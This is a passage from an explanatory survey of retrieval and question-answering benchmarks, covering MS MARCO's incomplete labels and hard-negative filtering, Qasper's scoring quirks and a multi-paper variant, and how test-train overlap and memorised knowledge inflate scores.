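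The defence holds for large differences between systems. At TREC in 2019, the best system using a pretrained language model scored 37% higher on passages than the best traditional one, far more than missing marks could explain. The defence is weaker when scores are close, and NIST's judgements are the better guide in those cases. Researchers still use these judgements. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) tested automatic relevance judges against the TREC Deep Learning collections and found that programs written once for each question agree with the human grades as well as the strongest LLM judges do.

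### The same marks as training data

MS MARCO is also used to train search systems. *Overview of the TREC 2020 deep learning track* (2021) compares the dataset's marks to click logs, which also record what someone chose but not what they rejected. Training a retriever requires both positive and negative examples, so researchers have to supply the negatives themselves.

Training works as follows. The retriever computes a similarity *s* between the question and each passage. For each question, the training procedure takes the marked passage, with similarity *s*⁺, and some negatives, with similarities *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, and tries to make this quantity small:

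loss = −log( e^(s⁺) / (e^(s⁺) + e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …) )

Suppose there is one negative and both passages have a similarity of 2. The fraction is 1/2 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the marked passage to 3 and lowers the other to 1, the loss falls to 0.13. This is the right change if the other passage is irrelevant. But if it is an unmarked passage that answers the question just as well, the retriever has learned to give a correct answer a lower score.

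Random passages from a corpus of 8.8 million are almost always irrelevant to the query, so they rarely cause errors when used as negative examples, but they are too easy for the retriever to learn much from. Researchers therefore add "hard negatives", which are unmarked passages that a search system ranked highly. Qu and colleagues found that about 70% of such passages were relevant.

Qu and colleagues measured the damage on the development questions:

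| Negatives used in training | MRR@10 |
|---|---|
| Marked passages of other questions | 0.333 |
| The same, plus unfiltered hard negatives | 0.260 |
| The same, plus filtered hard negatives | 0.364 |

To filter the hard negatives, they trained a second model, called a cross-encoder, that reads the question and the passage together. It is more accurate than comparing embeddings but too slow to run on millions of passages. They kept a hard negative only if the cross-encoder scored it below 0.1. They then used the same model to label passages for 1.7 million more questions that had no marked passages, which raised the benchmark score to 0.370.

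Better search improved the answers only slightly. On NQ-open, RocketQA's top 100 passages contained the answer for 88.5% of the questions, compared with 85.4% for DPR. With the same model extracting the answers, exact match rose from 41.5% to 42.0%.

Filtering has since become common, and some researchers now use a language model as the filter. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), a survey, still describes mislabelled negatives as a problem that can badly damage training.

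### Relabelling with language models

Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, corrected the labels. They began with a public collection of 1.6 million training examples for retrievers and kept seven of its datasets, which contain 680,000 examples, 485,823 of them from MS MARCO. Each example has a question, its marked passages and, in MS MARCO's case, 25 hard negatives.

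Checking every example with GPT-4o would have cost too much, so they worked in two stages. GPT-4o mini, a cheaper model, compared each question's hard negatives with the marked passage and flagged examples in which a negative seemed to answer the question. GPT-4o, which is more accurate, then rechecked the flagged examples.

In MS MARCO, GPT-4o mini flagged 391,965 examples and GPT-4o confirmed 326,301 of them, or 67% of all the examples. The paper's text gives a maximum of 56%, which does not match its counts. The share was 33% in the Natural Questions data and about 6% in HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that need several facts. MS MARCO's higher share is consistent with how its passages were marked. Many of its questions are also very general. For example, any decent definition correctly answers "name meaning yin and yang".

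The researchers tried three remedies: deleting the whole example, deleting only the mislabelled negatives, or relabelling those negatives as correct answers. Then they trained retrievers on each version and tested them on BEIR, a set of search tests from many fields, and AIR-Bench, which covers specialised subjects such as law and finance. Relabelling worked best. The table gives the average NDCG@10:

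| Retriever | Test | Original labels | Relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 (base) | BEIR, 16 datasets | 0.508 | 0.515 |
| E5 (base) | The 7 BEIR datasets not used in training | 0.425 | 0.445 |
| E5 (base) | AIR-Bench, 5 subjects | 0.368 | 0.386 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BEIR, 16 datasets | 0.504 | 0.518 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | The 7 BEIR datasets not used in training | 0.441 | 0.454 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AIR-Bench, 5 subjects | 0.348 | 0.365 |

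Deleting the affected examples slightly lowered the E5 model's score on BEIR, to 0.506, presumably because this removed most of MS MARCO.

The gains are a modest one or two points, and they come from correcting a mixture of datasets, so MS MARCO's share of them is unknown, though probably large, because 92% of the corrected examples came from it. The new labels are also far from perfect. Three people judged 670 of the pairs without seeing the models' labels. Their agreement with GPT-4o, measured by Cohen's κ (0 for chance agreement, 1 for complete agreement), was 0.39, and their agreement with GPT-4o mini was 0.32. In one case, a question asked which of two named magazines was about food, and GPT-4o wrongly accepted passages about other food magazines.

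The study corrected only the training data. The development and test sets still use the 2018 marks, so a retriever that learns from the corrected labels to prefer good unmarked passages could score lower on the MS MARCO leaderboard while getting better at search.

### Why training and testing on MS MARCO flatters a retriever

A retriever trained on MS MARCO has several advantages when tested on it. The training and test questions come from the same search engine and passed through the same filter. According to the 2023 overview, that filter kept only the 10–20% of English queries that looked answerable with a short passage. It dropped queries like "beef wellington recipe", which need a longer answer. In both sets, the same kind of editor chose the marked passages from the same kind of list, so a model can learn what such editors tend to choose.

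The original corpus also makes search easier. It contains only passages that Bing found for one of the million questions, which include the test questions. It therefore has much less text that is irrelevant to any question users ask than a company's document store does.

Retrievers trained on MS MARCO work on other collections, but less predictably. Craswell and colleagues' 2021 paper describes a BERT model that, after training on MS MARCO alone, got mixed results on three collections of news articles. Further training on social media posts gave it the best results of the time on all three. A later and larger model beat those results on one of the collections with MS MARCO training alone. During the Covid-19 pandemic, teams that had trained on MS MARCO also tended to do better at searching the medical literature. But Craswell and colleagues concluded that using such a ranker in a new field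 still requires collecting substantial data there.

A retriever or settings chosen by MS MARCO scores will therefore probably do worse on other documents. The scores are especially unreliable for comparing retrievers trained on the dataset with those that were not, because they favour the trained ones.

### From ranking passages to judging answers

Microsoft and NIST tried to remove some of these advantages. In 2021 the Deep Learning track moved to a new corpus, v2, with 11.9 million web documents cut into 138 million passages. Microsoft started from the old web addresses, found content for 2.7 million of them and added 9.2 million documents of the kind that had been useful to Bing users. Most of the corpus therefore no longer depends on the benchmark's questions.

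In 2021 the larger corpus contained so many relevant passages per question that the assessors ran out of budget before finding a reasonably complete set. From 2022 the organisers judged only passages, and only one from each group of near-duplicates. They also switched to Bing questions that editors had processed after the first million, so that no passage was in the corpus because of a test question.

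In 2023, the track's last year, the organisers also tried questions written by language models. The test set had 700 questions from Bing users, GPT-4 and T5, a smaller Google model. NIST judged 82 of them. The real and artificial questions ranked the systems in a similar order (τ = 0.85), and the organisers saw no clear sign that GPT-4's questions favoured systems using GPT-4. People still had to pick out the usable artificial questions. For the first time, systems that prompted a large language model somewhere in the search process beat those relying on smaller models trained for ranking.

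TREC's retrieval-augmented generation tracks, which began in 2024, use a later version of the MS MARCO documents with new questions. Assessors judge the written answers as well as the search results, including whether the answers are grounded in the passages, which the tracks call support. The original marks are therefore unnecessary, because a system that answers from a passage no editor ever saw can get full credit if the passage supports the answer.

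## Qasper: questions about one research paper

Qasper gives a system a question and the full text of one paper on natural language processing (NLP), so the system doesn't have to find the right document. It must answer the question or reply that the paper doesn't contain the answer, and it can also name the paragraphs that support its answer. The dataset is far smaller than Natural Questions or MS MARCO, but its questions are closer to what a specialist asks about a document. Researchers now use it mostly to test language models on long texts and sometimes, much less successfully, to test search across many papers.

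### Who asked and who answered

Dasigi and colleagues started with about 18,000 open-access NLP papers. They hired 25 people to write questions and a separate group of 51 to answer them. All were graduate students or freelancers who regularly read NLP papers, and the researchers paid them by the hour so that nobody gained by rushing.

Qasper's questions cover 1,585 papers. The question writers saw only titles and abstracts, and could search the collection for a subject that interested them, such as "commonsense". They were told to ask questions that the abstract did not answer but the rest of the paper probably would. In 94% of cases, the writer had not read the abstract before.

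The people who answered the questions first had to pass an exam. Each got a whole paper and all the questions about it. For each question, they decided whether the paper contained the answer. If it did, they marked the smallest set of paragraphs, tables or figures that supported the answer, then gave a short answer.

Of these answers, 51.8% are copied from the paper, 24.2% are in the annotator's own words, 13.9% are "yes" or "no", and 10.2% are "unanswerable". These are shares of answers, not questions. *Detect, Retrieve, Comprehend* (McDonald, Tsan and colleagues, 2022) counts 7,993 answers in the dataset, which is more than the number of questions because 44% of the questions have more than one answer.

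Among answerable questions that need only text, 55.5% of the answers are based on more than one paragraph, whereas in NQ-open a single sentence is often enough. No section of the papers holds most of the evidence, so a system can't do well by reading only the introduction or the experiments. About 3% of the answerable questions have no marked evidence because the answer is "no" and the paper never mentions the thing in question. A retriever that fetches a few passages can't establish that the rest of the paper doesn't mention it.

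Another 13% of the questions need a table or figure. Dasigi and colleagues left these out of their experiments because their models could only read text. Their published scores therefore cover about 87% of the dataset.

### Two scores and two human figures

Answer-F1 is the token F1 described earlier. One question asks which supervised machine learning models a paper uses, and the reference answer is "ZeroR, Naïve Bayes, J48, and random forest". Possible answers would score as follows:

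| Answer | Answer-F1 |
|---|---|
| Weka classifiers | 0 |
| They use four classifiers from the Weka toolkit: ZeroR, Naïve Bayes, J48 and random forest. | 0.67 |
| ZeroR, Naïve Bayes, J48 and random forest | 1 |

The first answer came from the best model of 2021. It is too vague, so its score of 0 is fair, but the second answer loses a third of the credit because it is a complete sentence. Extra words lower the score even more on yes/no questions. A correct 20-word reply that begins with "yes" scores about 0.10 against the reference "Yes".

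Evidence-F1 counts pieces of evidence instead of words. If an annotator marked two paragraphs and the system picks those two and one more, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and Evidence-F1 is 0.8.

Dasigi and colleagues estimated human performance by scoring each annotator against the others on test questions with at least three sets of annotations. The average was 60.9 for answers and 71.6 for evidence. They call these figures lower bounds because a system can match any of the references, while each person had one fewer to match, and because the annotators were practitioners, so experts in a paper's subject would probably do better. A score of 61 therefore doesn't show that a system reads papers as well as a person can.

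### How many of the reference answers are right

Dasigi and colleagues also checked 100 questions that had several answers. Only 207 of the 273 answers (75.8%) were correct, though 98% of the questions had at least one correct answer. An example they print of a copied answer also looks doubtful, because the question asks which five attributes of dialogue a paper analysed and the reference answer lists six things.

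Because of these errors, the researchers made sure that 98% of the test questions have more than one reference. A correct answer therefore nearly always has a correct reference to match, but a system can still get full credit for repeating an annotator's mistake.

Several recent studies use the development set, which is less well protected against wrong reference answers because only 74% of its 1,005 questions have more than one reference. If single references are wrong as often as those in the sample, about 6% of the development questions have only a wrong reference.

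### What a model scores without reading the paper

The main model in the 2021 experiments was LED, which can read 16,000 tokens at once, enough for 99% of the papers. Dasigi and colleagues trained it on Qasper's training questions and varied how much of the paper it saw. The table gives Answer-F1 on the test set, by type of answer:

| What LED read | Copied | Own words | Yes/no | Unanswerable | All |
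|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 5.9 | 7.4 | 66.4 | 66.7 | 22.5 |
| Question and introduction | 6.6 | 3.2 | 67.3 | 78.1 | 24.1 |
| Question and full paper | 31.0 | 15.8 | 70.3 | 26.2 | 32.8 |
| The same, with extra training in picking evidence | 30.0 | 15.0 | 68.9 | 45.0 | 33.6 |
| *People (lower bound)* | 58.9 | 39.7 | 79.0 | 69.4 | 60.9 |

A model that never saw the paper scored 22.5. Roughly three quarters of its score came from the yes/no and unanswerable questions, and it got almost nothing on answerable questions that need more than a yes or no. It had probably learned whether "yes" or "no" is more common, and which questions tend to have no answer.

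For a model trained like this one, the useful part of the scale therefore runs from about 22, not 0, to at least 61. LED's best score of 33.6 is less than a third of the way up that range. The overall score can also rise while one ability gets worse. When LED read the full paper, its overall score rose by ten points, but its score on unanswerable questions fell from 66.7 to 26.2 because it now tried to answer them.

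Dasigi and colleagues then gave models only the paragraphs that the annotators had marked. The best one, UnifiedQA-large, scored 61.4, about the same as the people. They concluded that better selection of evidence could close most of the gap between models and people. But this set-up reveals many of the answers, because a question that arrives with no evidence is almost certainly unanswerable or has the answer "no", which is why the researchers did not report separate scores for those types. UnifiedQA-large was also a stronger model than LED. When LED got the marked paragraphs, it scored only 45.0, so more than half of the improvement from 33.6 to 61.4 came from changing the model.

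The researchers also read 67 of LED's answers that scored below 0.10 on Answer-F1. Four were correct. Among the wrong answers to questions that needed a copied or written answer, the most common fault (34.5%) was replying "unanswerable" when the paper contained the answer.

### Long-document suites and later scores

Language models soon did better without any training on Qasper. *Visconde* (Pereira, Fidalgo and colleagues, 2022) used a reranker to pick the five most relevant paragraphs of the paper, then had GPT-3 explain how those paragraphs answered the question before giving the answer. It scored 49.1, against 53.1 for the best system trained on the dataset at the time. It scored 86.2 on yes/no questions, above the human figure, but only 21.7 on answers in the annotator's own words.

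Most people now see Qasper scores as part of a collection of long-document tests. *SCROLLS* (2022), an early collection of seven datasets, removed every paper shorter than 8,192 characters. This took out 176 questions on 63 papers that seemed to be of lower quality. It keeps the test answers private. *LongBench* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2023) took 200 questions from Qasper's test set, with papers averaging 3,619 words. It avoided the training questions because language models might already have seen them. GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k scored highest of the eight models tested, with 43.3. Llama2-7B-chat, which could read only about 4,000 tokens, scored 19.2, less than LED had scored without a paper.

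Researchers still use these 200 questions, often to check whether a faster way of running a model makes its answers worse, as *Draft-based Approximate Inference for LLMs* (2025) does. *MiniLongBench* (2025) offers an alternative that takes less compute than the full LongBench suite of 4,750 test items. *KVShareArena* (2026), which tests ways of reusing a model's stored computations, extended the 200 Qasper questions to 1,000, on 547 papers, with the same formatting. Having the text raised an 8-billion-parameter model's F1 by about 0.33 (33 points on the scale above). It raised LED's score by only 11 points in 2021, so the score now reflects reading much more than guessing.

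However, the papers are no longer considered long. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) puts the longest at roughly 9,000 tokens, which current models can easily read at once.

Scores from different studies look comparable but mostly aren't. All of these systems had to answer from a single paper that they were given:

| System | Answer-F1 | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| LED, Dasigi and colleagues | 33.6 | Test set, without those needing tables or figures |
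| GPT-3 with a reranker, Pereira and colleagues | 49.1 | Test set |
| UnifiedQA with a reranker, McDonald and colleagues | 40.2 | Test set, without the unanswerable questions |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, Bai and colleagues | 43.3 | 200 from the test set |

McDonald and colleagues dropped the unanswerable questions and extracted the text from PDF files, so their score of 40.2 can't be compared directly with the others. For a fair comparison, they retrained LED on the reduced dataset, and it scored 33.0.

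Other studies change the sample or the scoring even more:

- Tahri, Tannier and Haouat (2022), in *On the portability of extractive Question-Answering systems on scientific papers*, kept only questions with copied answers and text evidence. Their system gave one answer for each retrieved paragraph, up to ten in all, and they counted the best of them. Such a score rises with the number of tries, and it says little about a user who has to choose among ten answers. They themselves argue that word overlap is a poor guide to how well a system helps its user.
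- *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* gives the model no paper at all. It tests whether a model has kept a paper's content after training on it, and leaves out the unanswerable questions because a correct refusal doesn't show that the model remembers anything.
- *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) tests only the search. It merges the training, development and test questions, then drops the unanswerable ones, those without evidence and those with purely numerical answers. This leaves 4,303 questions on 1,508 papers.
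- *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) supplies the whole paper and scores the evidence that the model cites. Of the 1,005 development questions, 29 failed in at least one setting, mostly because the prompt was too long or over budget, so the main results cover 976.

These choices are reasonable for each study's purpose, but a Qasper score is hard to interpret without knowing the sample, the prompt and the rule for unanswerable questions.

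### Why the questions fail in a larger collection

People who build retrieval-augmented systems usually have many documents, so they may want to search all the Qasper papers as one corpus. *EGT-KG* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the 1,005 development questions, leaving their wording unchanged. The system had to search 5,253 chunks from 281 papers without knowing which paper a question was about. Averaged over five small language models, Answer-F1 was 13.3 with no documents and 15.9 with an ordinary search. One of the models, gemma2:9b, scored 14.3 when it searched all the papers and 33.4 in a separate test in which it was given the right paper.

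Yu and colleagues partly blame the questions, which often use pronouns where a search needs a precise term. A more basic problem is that many of the questions don't identify a paper. About a third, such as "What datasets do they use?", would fit most papers in the field, and in a corpus of 281 papers this question has perhaps 281 right answers. The rest fit only one paper but don't necessarily name it. Pereira and colleagues give the example "How is the text segmented?", which makes sense only next to its paper. The reference answer is that documents were divided into chunks before processing.

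A system that searches the whole corpus for that question might find a clear description of how another team split its text into words. That would normally count as successful retrieval, and the answer may be accurate and well supported, but it will score close to 0. The same can happen with a question labelled "unanswerable" if another paper in the corpus contains an answer.

None of this was a fault in the original task, because the question writers were asking about a particular paper and expected the reader to have it. A low score on a pooled corpus mostly reflects the paper title missing from the question, so it is a poor reason to reject a retriever.

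Scores without documents also vary between models. Yu and colleagues' models scored 13.3 without documents, while LED, a much older model, scored 22.5. LED had trained on 2,593 Qasper questions and had learned to give short answers and guess well. A score of 16 from a model not trained on Qasper and a score of 22 from one that was may both mean that the system found nothing useful.

### QASPER-MP: naming the paper

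The obvious fix is to say in the question which paper it is about. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues did this in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (October 2026), with a version they call QASPER-MP, for "multi-paper". Each question comes with the right paper and ten others drawn at random from the development set. About half the questions begin with an author's name, as in "In Smith et al., …", and the other half with two or three words from the title, as in "In the Winograd Schemas paper, …". The researchers kept these cues short because real users would type something similar. The model must return an answer and the numbers of the lines that support it.

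Banerjee and colleagues compared giving the model all 11 papers with giving it only the three paragraphs from those papers that an embedding search ranked highest. They presented the paragraphs either as a plain list or grouped under the title and abstract of the paper they came from. GPT-5 then scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1.

The first test had 50 questions, 38 answerable and 12 unanswerable. The table gives the average judge scores:

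| Model | Answerable: all 11 papers | Answerable: plain list | Answerable: grouped by paper | Unanswerable: all 11 papers | Unanswerable: plain list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.605 | 0.500 | 0.553 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.671 | 0.500 | 0.539 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.697 | 0.474 | 0.566 | 0.500 | 0.583 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.592 | 0.513 | 0.474 | 0.583 | 0.833 |
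| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.658 | 0.487 | 0.539 | 0.500 | 0.750 |

On the answerable questions, every model scored 0.05 to 0.13 higher with all 11 papers than with its better retrieval set-up. But on all 50 questions, the two approaches often scored about the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 0.60 with all the papers and 0.59 with the plain list.

The reason is that the retrieval systems replied "unanswerable" too often. When the search missed the right paragraph, the model had only irrelevant text and sensibly gave that reply. With the plain list, the models gave it for 24–40% of the answerable questions, compared with 13–18% when they were given all the papers. The reply scores 0 on an answerable question but 1 on an unanswerable one, even if the search failed and the system never checked whether the paper had the answer.

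How much this hides depends on the share of unanswerable questions. They make up 24% of this sample but only about 10% of the answers in Qasper. If 10% of the questions were unanswerable, Sonnet's scores above would average 0.59 with all the papers and 0.54 with the plain list, so the difference would be visible without splitting the questions. Any benchmark with unanswerable questions can have this problem, so it is safer to report scores for answerable and unanswerable questions separately.

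The sample has only 38 questions, so a difference of 0.05 amounts to two questions and 0.13 to five. The difference is in the same direction for all five models, but they answered the same questions, so their results aren't five independent confirmations.

### The follow-up with 200 questions

Banerjee and colleagues then ran three open-weight models on 200 questions, 150 of them answerable. On the answerable questions, the models again gave better answers with all 11 papers than with the best retrieval set-up, scoring higher by 0.16 for GPT-OSS-120B, 0.24 for GLM-5.2 and 0.07 for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. They refused 21–33% of the answerable questions with the plain list and 7–12% with all the papers.

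But the larger test didn't reproduce every result. Refusing helped GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5.2 on the unanswerable questions, while Nemotron scored lower on them with retrieval (0.33 to 0.42) than with all the papers (0.53). The refusals also no longer hid the difference between setups, since GLM-5.2 scored about 0.68 with all the papers and 0.53 with the plain list when both groups of questions were combined.

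The researchers also tested whether a better search would help. They put the paper's title in front of every paragraph before computing its embedding, which gives the retriever something to match with a cue like "the Winograd Schemas paper". This time the search covered all 281 development papers and returned ten paragraphs. The share of questions for which it found all the marked evidence rose from 43.5% to 61.0%. The judge scores on answerable questions rose for every model:

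| Model | All 11 papers | Ten paragraphs | Ten paragraphs, titles in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.757 | 0.473 | 0.607 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.623 | 0.490 | 0.587 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.701 | 0.497 | 0.623 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.735 | 0.497 | 0.597 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 0.523 | 0.433 | 0.467 |

GPT-5 scored 0.757 here with all 11 papers, compared with 0.605 in the first test, which shows how inaccurate a score from 38 questions can be. Even with 150 questions, the margin of error is about 0.07 either way.

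Adding titles closed roughly half of the gap on average. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the rest to removing paragraphs from their context, such as the definitions and methods that explain them. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because the models that read everything had 11 papers to read, while the search covered 281. Even with titles, the search also missed some of the marked evidence for 39% of the questions.

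The cues that identify each paper may be a further weakness. The layout that Banerjee and colleagues describe includes each paper's title, abstract and sections but not its authors. A model asked about "Smith et al." would then have to recognise the paper from memory or guess from the rest of the question, and titles in the index would not help the search. Adding author names to the index and the prompt would remove this possible weakness, and most real document collections store them anyway.

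## Answers the model already knows: benchmark scores with and without retrieval

A retrieval-augmented system can answer a benchmark question correctly without using the passages it retrieved, because the language model may have learned the answer in training. This is most likely with Natural Questions, which mostly asks about well-known facts from Wikipedia. A good score there may reflect what the model memorized more than how well the system finds and uses relevant passages.

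### Test questions that repeat training questions

Some of the answers a model already knows come from the benchmark's own training set. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) compared the test and training questions of NQ-open, TriviaQA and WebQuestions (an older set of search queries). The study includes the system for which a team led by Lewis coined the term retrieval-augmented generation.

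The researchers checked the answers automatically, ignoring case, punctuation and articles. They counted a test question as overlapping if any of its reference answers was also a reference answer to some training question. In NQ-open, 63.6% of test questions overlapped.

Software is less reliable at spotting repeated questions, so the researchers checked for them by hand. They drew 1,000 test questions at random from each dataset and, for each one, listed up to 50 training questions with the same or a similar answer. Three experts then looked for a training question that meant the same thing and had the same answer. They found one for 32.5% of the NQ-open sample. Two people both checked 100 questions and agreed on 93% of them.

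In a sample of 100 test questions that repeat a training question, 81 differed from it by only a word or two. For example, the test question "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" appears in the training set as "who does max voice in a goofy movie". No test question appears word for word in the training set, but questions were assigned to the two sets at random, so close variants ended up in both.

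The table shows exact match on NQ-open, with the test questions grouped by what they share with the training set:

| System | All | Repeated question | Only the answer repeated | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD, with retrieval | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG, with retrieval | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| DPR, with retrieval | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5-11B, from memory | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
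| BART, from memory | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copy the answer of the most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The last row shows the scores of a program that finds the closest training question and returns its answer. It did as well as BART, which suggests that BART had learned little beyond its training questions.

Because the RAG system uses BART as its generator, comparing the two rows gives a rough measure of what retrieval adds. The gain is 18 points overall, but only 3 points on repeated questions, compared with 24 on questions with new answers.

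Memorisation probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Lewis and colleagues point out that common answers, such as countries and small numbers, are more likely to appear in both the training and test sets, so questions with new answers tend to be about rarer things. A repeated answer alone also helps a model little. T5-11B scored 55 points lower on questions where only the answer was repeated than on questions that were themselves repeated. The 32.5% figure for repeated questions is therefore more worrying than the figure for repeated answers.

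### Three sources of remembered answers

A language model given no additional training on the dataset cannot benefit directly from this overlap. It may still have learned the answers, either from facts on Wikipedia and the web or from copies of the benchmark in its pretraining text (the text a model first learns from). Each possibility requires different evidence.

The test for training overlap, as described above, is to score repeated and new questions separately. Lewis and colleagues published their annotations so that others can do this.

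To check whether a model has seen the answer to a general-knowledge question, researchers have to search its pretraining text, which most companies keep secret. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, used nanochat, a family of small models whose pretraining text is public. For each of the 3,610 NQ-open test questions, they retrieved 100 documents from that text with BM25 and looked for the reference answer in them. A language model then read the words around each match and rejected coincidences, such as a basketball report that mentions South Carolina but not the championship in question. After this check, 66.2% of the questions had an answer in the text.

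Models often can't answer a question even when its answer is in their pretraining text. The best nanochat model, with 2.2 billion parameters, answered only 28% of such questions from memory. The larger models were more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in more than 50 documents as when it appeared in at most five. On questions without an answer in the text, one of the 1.9-billion-parameter models got 0.8% right by exact match, so the labels for whether the text contains an answer look sound. Large commercial models train on far more text, and every NQ-open answer comes from a Wikipedia page, so their training text probably contains nearly all of the answers.

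Copies of the benchmark in pretraining text are harder to identify. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) distinguishes cases where the text contains only the question from cases where it also contains the answer. Only the second kind exposes the model to the answer, but most checks look for shared wording and can't tell the two apart.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, counts a test item as contaminated if a large enough share of its tokens falls within eight-token sequences that also occur in the pretraining text. By this measure, 52% of Natural Questions was contaminated, but this had virtually no effect on the score. Meta chose the cutoff that gave the largest estimated gain from contamination, so no other cutoff would have shown a bigger effect. A plausible explanation is that Llama 3 had already learned the facts from Wikipedia, so seeing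 the questions too added nothing.

The right remedy depends on where the model learned the answers. Dropping repeated questions deals with training overlap, and writing new questions deals with copies of the benchmark, but a model could still answer new questions about well-known facts from general knowledge. All three sources raise the closed-book score, so that score is a reasonable first measure of the problem.

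### How much retrieval adds

*BERGEN* (Rau, Déjean and colleagues, 2024) compared the answers of six open models with and without retrieval on ten datasets. The models ranged from TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) to Llama 2 (70 billion). For each question, a neural retriever fetched 50 passages from a collection of 24.8 million 100-word Wikipedia passages, a reranker reordered them, and the model received the top five. An LLM graded the answers.

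The table shows the scores of one model, SOLAR (10.7 billion parameters), and the range of changes across all six:

| Dataset | Kind of question | SOLAR, closed-book | SOLAR, with retrieval | Change across six models, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Facts, many of them obscure | 39.2% | 63.1% | +20 to +33 |
| ASQA | Ambiguous questions | 69.0% | 81.1% | +10 to +31 |
| Natural Questions | Google queries | 65.9% | 80.3% | +6 to +25 |
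| HotpotQA | Questions that need several facts | 50.1% | 63.7% | +1 to +27 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 81.0% | 89.8% | +3 to +19 |
| WikiQA | Search queries | 89.3% | 92.2% | −4 to +10 |
| SciQ | Science exam questions | 90.2% | 87.2% | −5 to +2 |
| ELI5 | Requests for an explanation | 80.8% | 62.6% | −18 to 0 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Conversation | 80.8% | 62.3% | −21 to −4 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common mistakes | 70.1% | 51.2% | −19 to −2 |

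Rau and colleagues argue that a dataset is suitable for testing retrieval if retrieval can raise the score on it. They recommend the first five datasets in the table and warn that some general-knowledge datasets may be unsuitable for testing modern language models, which have already learned most of that knowledge.

The models' memory could explain the weak results on SciQ, where SOLAR got 90% right without any documents. It doesn't fit the results on ELI5, where all six models scored below their closed-book results even when given the gold passages. If the models simply knew the answers, the passages shouldn't have lowered their scores. The researchers also suggest that some reference answers are faulty and that long answers are hard to mark, and both seem more likely causes of the ELI5 results.

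Retrieval can raise scores on Natural Questions, but the gain depends heavily on the model. With retrieval, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) rose from 49% to 75%. Mixtral, which could already answer more of the questions without documents, rose only from 72% to 79%. With BM25 and no reranker, Mixtral and SOLAR each scored about nine points lower than with no documents.

The measured gain from retrieval also depends on how answers are marked. When Rau and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it contained the reference answer, SOLAR's gain on Natural Questions was 26 points instead of 14. Part of the larger gain probably comes from models copying the wording of the passages, which are from the same encyclopedia as the reference answers.

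### Newer models, and the other two benchmarks

All six models in BERGEN date from 2023 and 2024. Dammu, Roosta and colleagues (2026), in *iAGENTBENCH*, ran a similar comparison on newer models, though not on Natural Questions. They used 500 questions from each of three datasets, with the first page of web search results for retrieval. The datasets were HotpotQA; SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions selected because versions of GPT-4 got them wrong; and their own iAgentBench, whose questions need evidence from several sources on topics in the news.

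| Model | SimpleQA, closed-book → with search | HotpotQA, closed-book → with search | iAgentBench, closed-book → with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24% → 74% | 57% → 70% | 58% → 65% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17% → 66% | 46% → 54% | 36% → 53% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 20% → 73% | 50% → 65% | 49% → 64% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9% → 70% | 42% → 55% | 43% → 59% |

The same search tool seems to help a lot on SimpleQA but only modestly on HotpotQA. One reason is that SimpleQA selected for questions that models can't answer from memory, which leaves much more room for improvement. HotpotQA's multi-step questions are also harder to answer from one page of search results.

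Dammu and colleagues designed iAgentBench so that anyone can regenerate it from recent events, partly to prevent memorisation. Even so, the iAgentBench column shows that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 58% of the questions with no documents. Some of the events may have happened before the model was trained, or it may have guessed well from the wording.

Models may already know the answers to specialist questions too. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) tested models on medical questions, including exam questions. Retrieval often lowered the accuracy of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and changed the accuracy of models with 70 billion or more by only a point or two. Qwen2.5-72B scored 85.6% without retrieval, over two points higher than any 7-billion-parameter model scored with retrieval.

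For MS MARCO's written answers, the nearest equivalent is the 2020 comparison of BART with and without a Wikipedia search, but much of BART's score without the search probably comes from the form of its sentences. Memory of facts matters less in Qasper, because each question is about one paper. The question-only baseline got its score mostly by guessing. But a current model might remember the answer if a question names a famous paper.

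### What a small gain can hide

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly from memory. With retrieval, it gets 10 of the other 30 right, but misleading passages cause it to get 4 of the original 70 wrong:

| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 66 | 4 |
| Wrong from memory | 10 | 20 |

With retrieval, the score rises from 70 to 76, a net gain of six points from 14 changed answers. Only the 30 questions the model got wrong without retrieval could show a gain, so even a perfect retriever could add at most 30 points.

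A second retriever might correct 16 wrong answers and make 10 correct ones wrong. It would also score 76, although it finds 16 of the 30 missing facts and the first retriever finds only 10. The second would probably do better on a company's private documents, where the model knows almost nothing in advance.

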